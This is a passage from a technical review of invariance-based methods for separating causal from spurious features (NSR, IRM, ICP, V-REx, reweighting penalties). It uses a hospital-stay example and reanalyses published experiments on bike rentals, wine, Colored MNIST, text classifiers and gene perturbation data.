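In a nonlinear model the score does depend on the model, which can create further errors. If the output is severity multiplied by billed days, replacing a patient's severity has a larger effect for patients with more billed days. A shift in billed days then gives severity a positive score even though severity's distribution is stable.

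Vlontzos and colleagues are thinking of equipment offsets and batch effects in genomics, where the assumption is more plausible. If a laboratory assigns samples to batches at random, the samples' true characteristics have the same distribution in each batch, so any shift in a measurement between batches must come from the processing. Even so, a badly calibrated instrument can shift the measurement of a true cause, and NSR would then flag that cause.

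### Failure conditions

The score fails for some sets of environments, even when the causes are stable. With two environments, excluding the reference leaves only one number for each feature, and the variance of a single number is zero. Every feature then scores zero, so comparing the original hospital with its partner would not be enough.

Equal distances from the reference have the same effect. If B adds two days to every bill and C leaves two days off, both differ from A by two days, so billed days score zero. Vlontzos and colleagues simulated the schedule (0, 1, −1) and measured AUROC, the probability that a random spurious feature scores higher than a random cause. Chance is 0.5. The AUROC was 0.58 for moderate shifts but only 0.32 for large ones. Changing −1 to −0.4 raised it to 1.

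Choosing a different reference also solves the problem. With B as the reference, the distances are two and four days, and billed days score 0.053 again. With three or more environments, at least one reference gives unequal distances unless all the shifts are identical. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest using either the largest environment as the reference or the highest score over all references. Only the second option is guaranteed to include a reference that gives unequal distances.

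Spurious features are harder to detect when shifts are weak. When shifts are small compared with a feature's standard deviation, the score falls with the fourth power of their size, so halving the shifts divides the score by 16. If B and C added 0.2 and 0.4 days to their bills, instead of two and four, the score would drop from 0.053 to about 0.000025. That is below the 0.0001 to 0.0003 that causal features scored in the simulations from sampling error alone. With five environments of 2,000 cases each, spurious features scored above the sampling noise only when the largest shift reached about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

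Larger samples help because a true cause's score shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/n, while the error in a spurious feature's score shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. An analyst can set a threshold by shuffling the environment labels many times and recording how large the score gets by chance. This tests the hypothesis that the feature has the same distribution in every environment, which is a claim about causes only if the theorem's assumptions hold.

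A feature may also mix causal and spurious signal. If a share α of it comes from a cause, the score falls with the fourth power of 1 − α as α approaches 1. Vlontzos and colleagues conclude that an even mixture keeps only a sixteenth of the score of a purely spurious feature. In their simulations, however, the fitted power for values of α up to 0.7 was 2.58, which would leave about a sixth. The fourth power applies only to features that are almost entirely causal, and their scores are too small to distinguish from sampling noise at 5,000 cases per environment.

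When the simulated data met all the conditions, with at least five environments and shifts of at least one standard deviation, the method's AUROC was 1 in all 30 runs. With four causes and four spurious features, AUROC was at least 0.992 for five kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks. The feature rankings from different models had correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.53 to 0.61. The expected correlation is 0.57 if two models separate the causes from the spurious features perfectly but order each group at random, so the models agreed on the two groups but little on the order within each group. All these data came from the linear model in the theorem, so the results show that the formula is correct under its assumptions but don't show that those assumptions are common.

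### Bike rentals

The first real data set contains 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Vlontzos and colleagues use domain knowledge to label eight of the 12 features as causes: temperature, "feeling" temperature, humidity, wind speed, type of weather, hour, working day and holiday. They label season, month, weekday and year as non-causal. The environments are five groups of months.

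Precision at 7 is the share of true causes among the seven features a method ranks as most causal. The table also includes the precision expected from a random ranking. The lasso ranks features by the size of their coefficients, and the ensemble averages the three NSR rankings listed above it.

| Method | Bikes: precision at 7 | Bikes: AUROC | Wine: precision at 7 | Wine: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
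| Linear NSR | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| SHAP NSR | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Permutation NSR | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Lasso | 0.58 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Random ranking | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Vlontzos and colleagues describe their best result as recovering six of the eight causes. But its precision of 0.75 means an average of 5.25 causes among the top seven features, compared with 4.67 for a random ranking. The averages cover four "shift types" that the paper does not define, and they have no error bars. They also report that a permutation test classified 10 of the 12 features correctly with four false negatives, but four errors leave only eight correct, the same number as calling every feature a cause.

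Linear NSR, the version that the theorem covers, ranked the features no better than chance. The two better versions replace the CSR with standard measures of a feature's importance. Permutation NSR trains a separate random forest in each environment and shuffles one feature at a time. SHAP NSR uses SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. Its precision was 0.66 when the forests fitted their own environments too closely, and it reached 0.75 only after the researchers simplified the forests. Because these versions use models fitted for the purpose, their results provide little evidence of how well they would audit a model that someone else has already trained.

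A more basic problem is that temperature, which Vlontzos and colleagues list as a cause, shifts by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between environments. They say that the data satisfy their assumption of stable causes because the averages of hour and working day barely change while temperature shifts. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013), the temperature scale runs from −8 to 39 °C, so the shift covers 13% to 20% of the range. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C within each environment, and that half of the other environments are 6.2 °C from the reference and half are 9.4 °C away. Its score would then be about 0.017, more than 50 times the sampling noise in the simulations. The temperature shift is therefore evidence both that the environments differ enough for NSR to work and that NSR's main assumption fails.

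The choice of environments largely determines the other scores too. Month and season differ between groups of months by construction, so they would look spurious whatever their relationship to rentals. Every month contains every hour of the day and day of the week, so hour and weekday would both look causal, although only hour is on the list of causes. A linear score is therefore unlikely to match the labels.

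Other studies of the same data treat the weather as what changes. *Anchor regression* (2018) first removes the effects of working day, weekday and holiday, on the grounds that shifting those would not be sensible, and keeps the four numerical weather variables as features. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) assumes that the processes behind temperature, humidity and wind differ between seasons.

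The equation for rentals may not be stable either. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, tried several methods on a split by month and found all of them so unstable that they suspected the rental mechanism itself was changing. When they used seasons as environments, their search for an invariant set of weather variables selected humidity and wind speed but not temperature. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, treated each day as an environment and ran ICP on the four weather variables, but ICP returned no features in any of five rounds. These analyses used only weather variables, so they do not show what would happen with all 12 features, but none of them supports the idea that the causes of bike rentals stay constant from month to month.

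### Wine quality

The second data set has 11 chemical measurements for each of 6,497 red and white wines. Vlontzos and colleagues count six of the measurements as causes of the tasters' quality scores. Precision at 7 was between 0.50 and 0.57, compared with 0.55 for a random ranking. Only linear NSR had an AUROC above 0.5. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute the weak results to small environments, some with only 425 wines, and recommend the linear version when environments have fewer than about 1,000 cases.

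Another possible explanation is how they formed the environments. They grouped the wines by colour and density, which is itself one of the 11 features. Density depends heavily on alcohol and sugar, so grouping wines by density also separates them by alcohol and sugar content. Alcohol plausibly affects how a wine tastes, but under NSR its shift between the groups would count as evidence against it.

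## Which shifts each method can and cannot see

Vlontzos and colleagues also compare NSR with IRM and ICP. They conclude that NSR works better in asymmetric real-world environments and IRM works better in symmetrically designed ones. They base this on a proposition about spurious features whose means shift, and on simulations with a few chosen shift schedules.

### Three conditions for a shift in the mean

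Let β be the amount by which an environment shifts the mean of a spurious feature. To compare the methods, Vlontzos and colleagues reduce IRM and ICP to scores for one feature at a time. Each score is the variance, across environments, of a single quantity:

- For the "IRM" score, the quantity is the gradient of the squared error when a coefficient of 1 on feature X_j predicts Y without an intercept: −2·(E[X_j·Y] − E[X_j²]).
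- For the "ICP" score, it is the intercept of a regression of Y on X_j within the environment.

Under the assumptions of the NSR theorem, and if the causes average zero, neither quantity varies for a cause. For a spurious feature, the gradient is a constant plus 2β², and the intercept is proportional to β. The three detection conditions are therefore:

- NSR detects the feature if the distances |β − β_ref| from the reference environment are not all equal.
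- The IRM score detects it if β² varies.
- The ICP score detects it if β varies.

We can check two schedules by hand in the hospital example, with three hospitals, all noise variances equal to 1, and every variable measured from an average of zero. The gradient for billed days is then 2·(1 + β²) and the intercept is −2β/3. For severity, the gradient and intercept are both zero at every hospital.

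Suppose hospital A adds a day to every bill, B leaves a day off and C bills accurately. The schedule is (1, −1, 0), with C as the reference. A and B are both one day away from C, so billed days have an NSR of zero. The gradients are 4, 4 and 2, which gives an IRM score of 8/9. The intercepts are −2/3, 2/3 and 0, so the ICP score is also positive.

If A leaves a day off while B and C each add one, the shifts are (−1, 1, 1). A is then two days from C and B is zero days from C, and billed days have an NSR of 0.019. But the gradient is 4 at all three hospitals, so the IRM score is zero. The intercepts are 2/3, −2/3 and −2/3.

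Vlontzos and colleagues simulated both schedules 50 times with 2,000 cases per environment. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Detects if | AUROC for (1, −1, 0) | AUROC for (−1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSR | distances from the reference differ | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| IRM score | β² varies | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| ICP score | β varies | 0.76 | 0.77 |

### Two results the conditions do not predict

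The IRM score should do no better than chance on (−1, 1, 1), but its AUROC was 0.87. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute this to sampling error. The estimated gradients vary a little between environments even when the true ones are equal, and they vary more for spurious features than for causes.

A calculation for the hospital example supports this explanation. The estimated gradient for billed days has ten times the sampling variance of the one for severity. With three hospitals, billed days would score higher than severity in about 10 out of 11 data sets, an AUROC of 0.91. More data would not change this ranking, because both sampling variances shrink at the same rate. However, a test that allowed for each feature's sampling error would flag neither feature.

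Vlontzos and colleagues write that NSR avoids this problem. However, the same problem probably explains its AUROC of 0.32, well below chance, for large symmetric shifts. When bills at A and B are both far from those at C, the average movement is large compared with its sampling error. Dividing by the squared mean then pushes the score for billed days even closer to zero than the score for severity.

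The ICP score should detect both schedules but reached only 0.76 and 0.77. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute this to the small number of environments, since a variance estimated from three to five values is unreliable. That doesn't fully explain the result, because in the hospital example, with 2,000 patients per hospital, the intercepts at A and B would be more than 40 standard errors apart, and three hospitals would be enough. Many of the simulated spurious features may also have been only weakly related to Y. The slope multiplies the shift, so a feature with a slope near zero has an almost constant intercept however far its mean moves.

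### Changing the reference

NSR fails on (1, −1, 0) only because C is the reference. With A as the reference, B is two days away and C is one, and billed days score about 0.01, far above the sampling noise in the simulations. On (−1, 1, 1), NSR detects the billed days with C as the reference but would miss them with A, because B and C are both two days from A.

Three or more environments whose shifts are not all equal always include a suitable reference. If the shifts take at least three different values, an environment with the lowest shift is at unequal distances from the others. If they take only two values, at least two environments share a value, and either of these is at distance zero from the other but at a nonzero distance from any environment with a different shift.

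An analyst who takes the highest NSR over all references therefore detects any difference in means among three or more environments, given enough data. This is the same condition as for the ICP score, and it covers every schedule the IRM score can detect. Taking the maximum also gives each cause more chances of a high score by accident, so the analyst has to set the threshold for the maximum, not for a single reference.

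### Adding an intercept or moving the origin

The IRM score's failure on (−1, 1, 1) is just as fragile, because it depends on measuring both stays and bills relative to the average stay. Suppose the analyst instead uses the raw numbers, with an average stay of five days and average bills of four days at A and six at B and C. The gradients are then −6, 14 and 14, and the score is clearly positive. Subtracting the pooled average of the bills, a routine step before fitting a model, also removes the failure, because the shifts become −4/3, 2/3 and 2/3, whose squares differ.

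Subtracting each hospital's own average would be a mistake, because it removes the shift that all three scores are meant to detect.

Adding an intercept also helps. If the prediction is the bill plus a constant c, the squared error has a second gradient, with respect to c, equal to 2·(β + c), which varies whenever β does. A score that included this gradient would detect any difference in means, whatever the origin.

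### How the scores differ from the published methods

The score that Vlontzos and colleagues call IRM differs from the IRMv1 penalty. IRMv1 squares the derivative in each environment and adds the squares, so a gradient of 4 at every hospital would count as a large violation, even though its variance across hospitals is zero. IRMv1 also takes the derivative with respect to the scale of the whole trained predictor, whereas their score uses a single feature with a coefficient of 1.

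Fixing the coefficient at 1 makes the score depend on units. If each unit of severity added two days to the stay, the gradient for severity would be −2·s1, and the score would flag severity, even though it is a cause, whenever the spread of severity differed between hospitals. IRMv1 would learn the coefficient of 2 and would not flag it.

Two published methods are closer to the score. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, proposed IGA, whose penalty on differences between gradients covers all the parameters of a trained model together. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, use a condition called inner-product invariance. It requires

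E[X_k·(Y − X·β⁰)]

to be the same in every environment for each feature X_k, where β⁰ is the full list of causal coefficients. They prove that this holds if each environment adds its own disturbance to the features but not to Y, even when hidden variables affect both. Measurement error in the features does no harm if its distribution is the same in every environment.

To estimate the coefficients from two environments, the method takes the differences between their average products of features with each other and with Y, and solves the resulting linear equations. It needs no search over sets. When only the mean of the bills shifts, the equations reduce to

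(weight on billed days)·(difference in β²) = 0

Hospitals with shifts of 1 and 0 therefore fix the weight on billed days at zero but leave the weight on severity undetermined, while shifts of 1 and −1 determine neither weight. The condition on β² is thus a property of this family of methods when the data contain no intercept, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that how the variables are centred needs attention. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) builds on the same invariance with an estimator that moves towards the causal coefficients as it puts more emphasis on the differences between environments.

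The condition also carries over to IRMv1, to a surprising extent. For the predictor b1·X1 + b2·X2 + c, half the derivative is

(b1 + b2)(b1 + b2 − 1) + b2(b2 − 1) + b2² + (c + b2·β)²

On (−1, 1, 1), the predictor 2/3·X1 + 1/3·X2 makes this zero at every hospital. Its risk is 2/3, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, so IRMv1 keeps the billed days. The intercept c does not prevent that outcome, because training can leave it at zero. Moving the origin of the bills does not help, since c can undo the move. In general, if the shifts take only two values, some c makes the last term equal at both. With three different values this is impossible unless b2 = 0, so IRMv1 succeeds on (1, −1, 0).

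The full IRM constraint excludes the predictor 2/3·X1 + 1/3·X2. Its errors average a third of a day in one direction at A and in the opposite direction at B and C, so each hospital would do better with a different constant. IRMv1 does not detect this because its dummy classifier can only rescale the predictions. This is another example of the gap between IRM and IRMv1 that Kamath and colleagues identified. Letting the dummy classifier add a constant would close that gap here.

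V-REx behaves like IRMv1 on both schedules because its risk contains the same term, (c + b2·β)². This is why the identification theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* requires three different interventions on each feature.

The ICP score has even less in common with ICP itself. On both schedules the empty set passes ICP's test, so ICP returns no variables. ICP does reject every set that contains billed days, but as Peters and colleagues note, intervening on a descendant of Y only rules that variable out as a parent.

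In the model that Vlontzos and colleagues simulate, the spurious features do not depend on Y, so a set containing all the causes and a spurious feature is still invariant, and ICP would not reject it. The intercept of a regression on a spurious feature alone shifts only because that regression leaves out the causes. The same omission could make the score flag a true cause. If severity and age both lengthen hospital stays and one hospital has older patients, the intercept of the regression on severity alone will differ there, although {severity, age} is an invariant set.

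### Symmetric and asymmetric environments

The claim about symmetry does not follow from the three conditions. Suppose an experimenter adds a day to every bill at two hospitals and removes a day from every bill at two others. The schedule (1, −1, 1, −1) is symmetric, yet β² is 1 at every hospital and the IRM score does not detect the billed days. NSR detects them whichever hospital is the reference, because the distances are always a mix of zeros and twos.

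Asymmetry does not favour NSR over IRM either. Vlontzos and colleagues also simulated an irregular schedule, (0, 1.5, −0.9, 0.6, −1.2), which meets all three conditions, and the IRM score had an AUROC of 1.00. Shifts that nobody chose will rarely be exactly equal in size or equally far from a reference, so all three conditions should hold in most real data. The size of the shifts relative to sampling error then matters more than their symmetry. The tests on bike rentals and wine did not include IRM or ICP, so they cannot settle the question.

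The claim fits one common design, in which an unaltered control environment lies between two others, one shifted up and one shifted down by the same amount. An analyst would naturally choose the control as the reference, and NSR would then fail. Choosing another reference fixes this without switching to IRM.

Experiments with IRM suggest that how much the environments differ matters. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained text classifiers in two environments whose spurious correlations lay symmetrically around a fixed strength, for example 0.75 and 0.95 around 0.85. Accuracy in new environments tended to rise as the gap widened, and with no gap IRM reduced to ERM. All the pairs were symmetric, so the experiment does not show whether symmetry helps. The three conditions do not cover this experiment, because it varied the strength of a correlation and they assume that only the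 mean of the spurious feature changes.

The methods respond to different features of the shifts. NSR depends on distances from a reference, the gradient score on squared shifts, and the intercept score on the shifts themselves. These differences seldom matter for a change in means, because a better reference or an intercept removes most of them, but they matter more for other kinds of change.

### Other kinds of change

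Of the four methods, only ICP identifies severity when the distribution of a cause changes. V-REx can even penalise the causal predictor if the noise in Y is larger for some patients than for others. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) addresses this by comparing weighted risks, which can be equal even when the plain risks are not. It also reports that IRM needs a lot of data under this kind of shift, even in a toy example.

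The methods differ most clearly when the noise of Y changes, because IRMv1 finds severity but ICP and V-REx do not. NSR also gives the right answer, although its theorem does not cover this case. Noisier stays increase the spread of billed days but do not change severity. If sY is 1, 4 and 9 at the three hospitals and A is the reference, billed days score 0.012 and severity scores zero.

The link from Y to its effect changes if, for example, one hospital bills one unit per day of stay, another bills two and a third bills three. V-REx and IRMv1 then drop the billed days. NSR also flags them, but only because their spread differs between hospitals. NSR misses a change in the link that doesn't alter the feature's distribution.

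In Colored MNIST, the main image experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, but about half the images are red in all three. If colour were a single column in a table, a linear model's NSR for it would be close to zero, so colour would be marked as a cause. IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM and a maximum of 75% for any predictor that ignores colour.

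The table summarises the hospital example for unlimited data and a very large λ. We assume that there are at least three hospitals, that the changing quantity has a different value at each, and that the reference for NSR gives unequal distances.

| What changes | ICP returns | V-REx uses | IRMv1 uses | NSR flags as spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a spurious feature (billed days) | nothing (the empty set passes) | severity | severity | billed days |
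| Distribution of a cause (severity) | severity | both features | both features | both features, severity more strongly |
| Noise in Y (the stay) | nothing (no set passes) | billed days | severity | billed days |
| Link from Y to its effect (units billed per day) | nothing (the empty set passes) | severity | severity | billed days, if their distribution changes |

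## Environments built on purpose

Choosing between these methods requires some idea of how the environments differ. This is easiest to know for *designed environments*, where an experimenter chose the differences. There are four main kinds.

| Kind | Who decides what changes | Does anyone know the true causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated equations | The researcher, who writes every equation | Yes, all of them |
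| Edited or resampled data | The researcher, who adds a feature or alters how often it goes with the outcome | Partly, since the altered feature is not a cause |
| Physical or biological interventions | The experimenter picks the target, but the system determines what else changes | Mostly for a purpose-built device, partly for a living cell |
| Reweighting of one dataset | The analyst, who picks a rule for the weights | No |

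Most of the tests in earlier sections used simulated equations, which let the researcher ensure that the environments disturb every parent and every descendant of Y, as parent and descendant activation require. But the researcher's choice of environments can also determine which method performs best, as it did for V-REx in the simulations of Krueger and colleagues. The other three kinds of environment use at least some real data.

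### Editing and resampling data

The best-known edited dataset is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built in 2019 from images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit can predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. In training, colour therefore predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average, more often than shape does.

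| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Krueger and colleagues, who published the V-REx score, note that some of the scores in their comparison came from tuning on the test set. This matters because someone tuning only on the training environments would have no reason to choose a strong penalty. On new images from those environments, a model that uses colour is right about 85% of the time, and one that ignores it is right at most 75% of the time. In a standard benchmark that allows only training environments for choosing settings, ERM averaged 52.0% on Colored MNIST, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%, so neither penalty had a clear advantage over ERM. These averages are not comparable with the scores in the table, because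 each environment takes a turn as the test set in the benchmark.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, from November 2026, applies the same idea to text. The researchers ran each text through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed, and trained a single linear layer on its output. ERM and IRMv1 thus had the same inputs and parameters and differed only in the training loss. The three tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a plot description came from a thriller or a romance. The researchers created shortcuts in three ways:

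- *Label-generated features*: They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test environment.
- *Confounding*: A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misrepresented the hidden variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test environment.
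- *Selection bias*: They inserted nothing and only chose which texts to keep. For example, long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of one training environment, 90% of the other and none of the test environment.

The table gives the accuracy of ERM and then of IRMv1 in the test environment, where the shortcut points the wrong way.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
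| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 gained 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on new texts that resembled the training data, where the shortcut still worked.

The researchers set λ to 100 after comparing accuracies on reversed shortcuts, which requires access to the new environment. The same comparison weakens the result for confounding, because ERM beat IRMv1 in all 12 confounding settings (three datasets at four levels of label noise, averaged over two shortcut strengths), by 2.3 to 5.4 points at λ = 100. The researchers nevertheless describe IRM as consistently better. IRM's advantage under confounding seems to depend on how they set up the shortcut.

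IRMv1's advantage over ERM also depends on how unreliable the researchers made the real signal. With the label-generated shortcut and no flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7% on news articles and IRMv1 scored 73.3%. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRMv1 reached 80.5%. ERM relies on a shortcut mainly when the shortcut predicts better than the text, and flipping labels makes that happen, as in Colored MNIST.

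IRMv1 began to improve on ERM with even a small gap between the training environments, and a wider gap helped more. Yoshida and Slavakis, by contrast, report poor results for IRMv1 in similar environments. One likely reason for the difference is that a single linear layer cannot memorise the 35,000 to 50,000 texts in each environment, so the penalty does not vanish as it can in a large network.

A film's genre affects the words in its plot description, so every useful word is an effect of Y rather than a cause. IRMv1 keeps such words when they are stable, so its success here is evidence that it predicts well but not that it finds causes. That success also depends on having equal numbers of thrillers and romances in every environment. Suppose a word appears in 30% of romances and 10% of thrillers. With equal numbers, a description containing the word has a 75% chance of being a romance. If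 only 20% of the films are romances, the chance falls to 43%, even though the word is just as common within each genre as before. If the share of romances differed between environments, the best predictor would differ too, and IRM would treat the word as unstable.

In the confounding experiments, the researchers also changed only the link between the hidden variable and the inserted word. They report that IRM fails if the hidden variable's effect on the label changes instead. Even a change in how common the hidden variable is can alter the best predictor, as when one hospital has older patients and nobody recorded age. In all nine experiments, the researchers changed the spurious link and kept the rest of the problem fixed, which is the condition IRM assumes. The results show that IRMv1 can exploit such a difference between environments, but two real hospitals may differ in many other ways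 at once.

Two further experiments used more meaningful shortcuts. One used 397,000 short biographies, and the model had to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. The association between profession and gender is real, but the researchers set its strength by resampling. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the typical gender for their profession, and in the test environment none did. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRMv1, with gains for every pair.

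The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%), because ERM relied more on gender when the biographies offered few other cues. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 reached only 47.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers again flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a competitive predictor, and set λ to 1,000. In a single run with six professions, ERM alone scored 70.6% on reversed data, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the gender cue.

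The other experiment put actors' names into film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones. This pairing held 100% of the time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1 (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

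IRMv1 depended less on the names but was less accurate overall, at 70.4% compared with 73.9%. A λ of 10 raised overall accuracy to 74.5% but left most of the dependence in place. Even at λ = 100, the names still affected the model's predictions. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews and raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones. These effects partly cancel, so the average loss of 4.9 points understates the names' influence. The researchers suggest that the two names carry unequal associations from pretraining, which a single penalty suppresses at different rates.

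### Intervening on devices and cells

Someone who intervenes on a physical system chooses the target but cannot guarantee that nothing else changes. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices that come close to guaranteeing this. One is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers, and the other is a tunnel in which a coloured light shines through two polarisers and past several sensors. Known physics and separate experiments establish which variables affect which.

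One experiment used linear regressions with more and more features to predict the reading of the first light sensor, whose parents are the red, green and blue settings of the light source. The fitted regressions were then tested under interventions on the light, the sensor settings and the angle of a polariser. The regression on the three parents was the most stable. Regressions with extra features had lower errors on data like the training data, but higher errors when an intervention affected those features. A constant prediction also had the same error everywhere, except where an intervention changed the light source.

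This real system shows the same pattern as the hospital example, which supports the premise that a cause keeps its relationship to the outcome. The result does not show that a method can find the causes, because the researchers already knew which three features to use. The known graph also has gaps. Gamella and colleagues point out that a missing arrow does not rule out a weak effect, and that outside air pressure affects all the barometers at once.

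Hidden causes can be a serious problem even in a system this simple. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) used the light tunnel to compare methods for tracing an abnormal reading back to its root cause, which is a different task from testing invariance. One method scored 100% when the data included the true cause, but its score fell by 50 points when the researchers hid that cause.

Researchers can check predictions about genes but seldom know the full set of causes. Peters and colleagues tested ICP on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of normal yeast and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene, so ICP did not use information about which gene each strain lacked. To check a claim that gene A affects gene B, they used the strain without A, which they had kept out of the analysis. They counted the claim as correct if the activity of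 B in that strain fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. About 9% of all pairs meet this criterion.

ICP selected eight pairs, and six were correct. The other methods ranked pairs by correlation or by an estimated causal graph, and only one or two of their top eight were correct. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand attempts. This is good evidence that ICP produces few false positives on real interventions, but it selected only eight of some nine million possible pairs. When Peters and colleagues relaxed their requirement that at least one set fit the data well, ICP selected 21 pairs, and nine were correct.

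Deleting a gene reveals its total effect, which may pass through other genes, so the test cannot confirm that A is a parent of B. Newer Perturb-seq experiments, which reduce the activity of selected genes and then measure the activity of many genes in each cell, share this difficulty. *Proxy-Adjusted Causal Discovery from Targeted Interventions* (2026) notes that a gene may respond directly or through a chain of other genes. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) compares its estimated network with a map of where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, but warns that attachment is not the same as a causal effect. The interventions are also imperfect, and the same study dropped genes whose activity fell by less than half when targeted. Researchers therefore often use Perturb-seq data to measure how well a model predicts under new interventions,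 which does not require a list of true causes.

### Reweighting a single dataset

In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) start from a single environment and create others by weighting cases according to what the model predicts for them. For example, one environment might contain only the patients with a predicted stay of less than five days. A predictor passes their test if its risk is the same in every such environment. The method resembles V-REx, except that it compares patients with short and long predicted stays instead of patients at different hospitals.

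Let g be the predictor and R its overall risk. For a threshold s, the method computes

E[(Y − g(X))² · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − R·P(g(X) ≤ s)

where 1{g(X) ≤ s} is 1 for cases with a prediction of at most s and 0 for the rest. The penalty is the average of the square of this quantity, with thresholds drawn from the distribution of the predictions. If the squared error averages 1 in the half of patients with shorter predicted stays and 3 in the other half, the overall risk is 2. At the threshold between the halves, the quantity is 0.5·1 − 2·0.5 = −0.5, which contributes 0.25. The penalty is zero only if the average squared error is the same at every predicted value.

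Two assumptions connect this to causes. The first is that Y equals a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of the function's value. The causal predictor then has the same average error at every predicted value, so its penalty is zero. This assumption fails if stays vary more among severe cases than among mild ones. The second, which Yang and colleagues call orthogonality, is that any other predictor with zero penalty has predictions uncorrelated with the noise in Y. Under both assumptions, the causal predictor has the lowest risk of all predictors with zero penalty, and the method approaches it as λ and the sample size grow.

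The hospital example violates orthogonality if all the noise is Gaussian. At hospital A, least squares gives severity and billed days weights of 0.5 each. Its errors are independent of both features, so its penalty is zero, and its risk of 0.5 is lower than the causal predictor's risk of 1. Its predictions have a covariance of 0.5 with the noise in the stay, which violates orthogonality. The method therefore returns the ERM predictor for any λ. Yang and colleagues point out that this happens with any jointly Gaussian data in which least squares differs from the causal predictor.

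The simulations avoid this by using noise that clusters around two values. With one parent and one effect of Y, ERM had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data, but its error rose to between 8.93 and 13.86 when the equation for the effect changed. With λ set to a million, the new method had an error of about 4.0 in every case, the same as the causal predictor. In a nonlinear version with a neural network, the estimates were closest to the causal function when λ was 100 or 500, and at 10,000 the estimate was further from it than ERM's. There is no rule yet for choosing λ from the data. The paper also gives a test of whether a fixed predictor has constant error, but a predictor that passes is not necessarily causal, because orthogonality cannot be tested in a single dataset.

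Reweighting patients by their features never changes the distribution of Y given those features, so no weighting of hospital A's patients could reproduce the less accurate billing at hospital B. The evidence about causes comes entirely from the shape of the noise within one dataset. This makes the method closer in this respect to LiNGAM, which also needs non-Gaussian noise, than to ICP.

An analyst with several real environments can compute the penalty separately in each one and average the results. The error must then be constant within each hospital but may differ between them, so this version tolerates unequal noise in Y, as IRM does. The resemblance is exact for linear predictors when all the variables are Gaussian and average zero. The penalty is then zero in an environment only if

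E[g(X)·(Y − g(X))] = 0

which is also when IRMv1's derivative is zero. In the hospital example, this version would therefore approach the same predictors as IRMv1, and it would also accept the spurious combination −0.2·X1 + X2.

Yang and colleagues tested these penalties on Perturb-seq data from human cells by predicting the activity of one gene, EIF1, from that of nine others. The training data included untouched cells and up to ten environments, each with reduced activity of one of these ten genes. The test data came from 50 environments that targeted other genes. The table gives the average error in the worst test environment. The DRIG method penalises higher error in the intervention environments than in the untouched cells.

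| Intervention environments in training | Ordinary regression | DRIG | Reweighting penalty | DRIG plus reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

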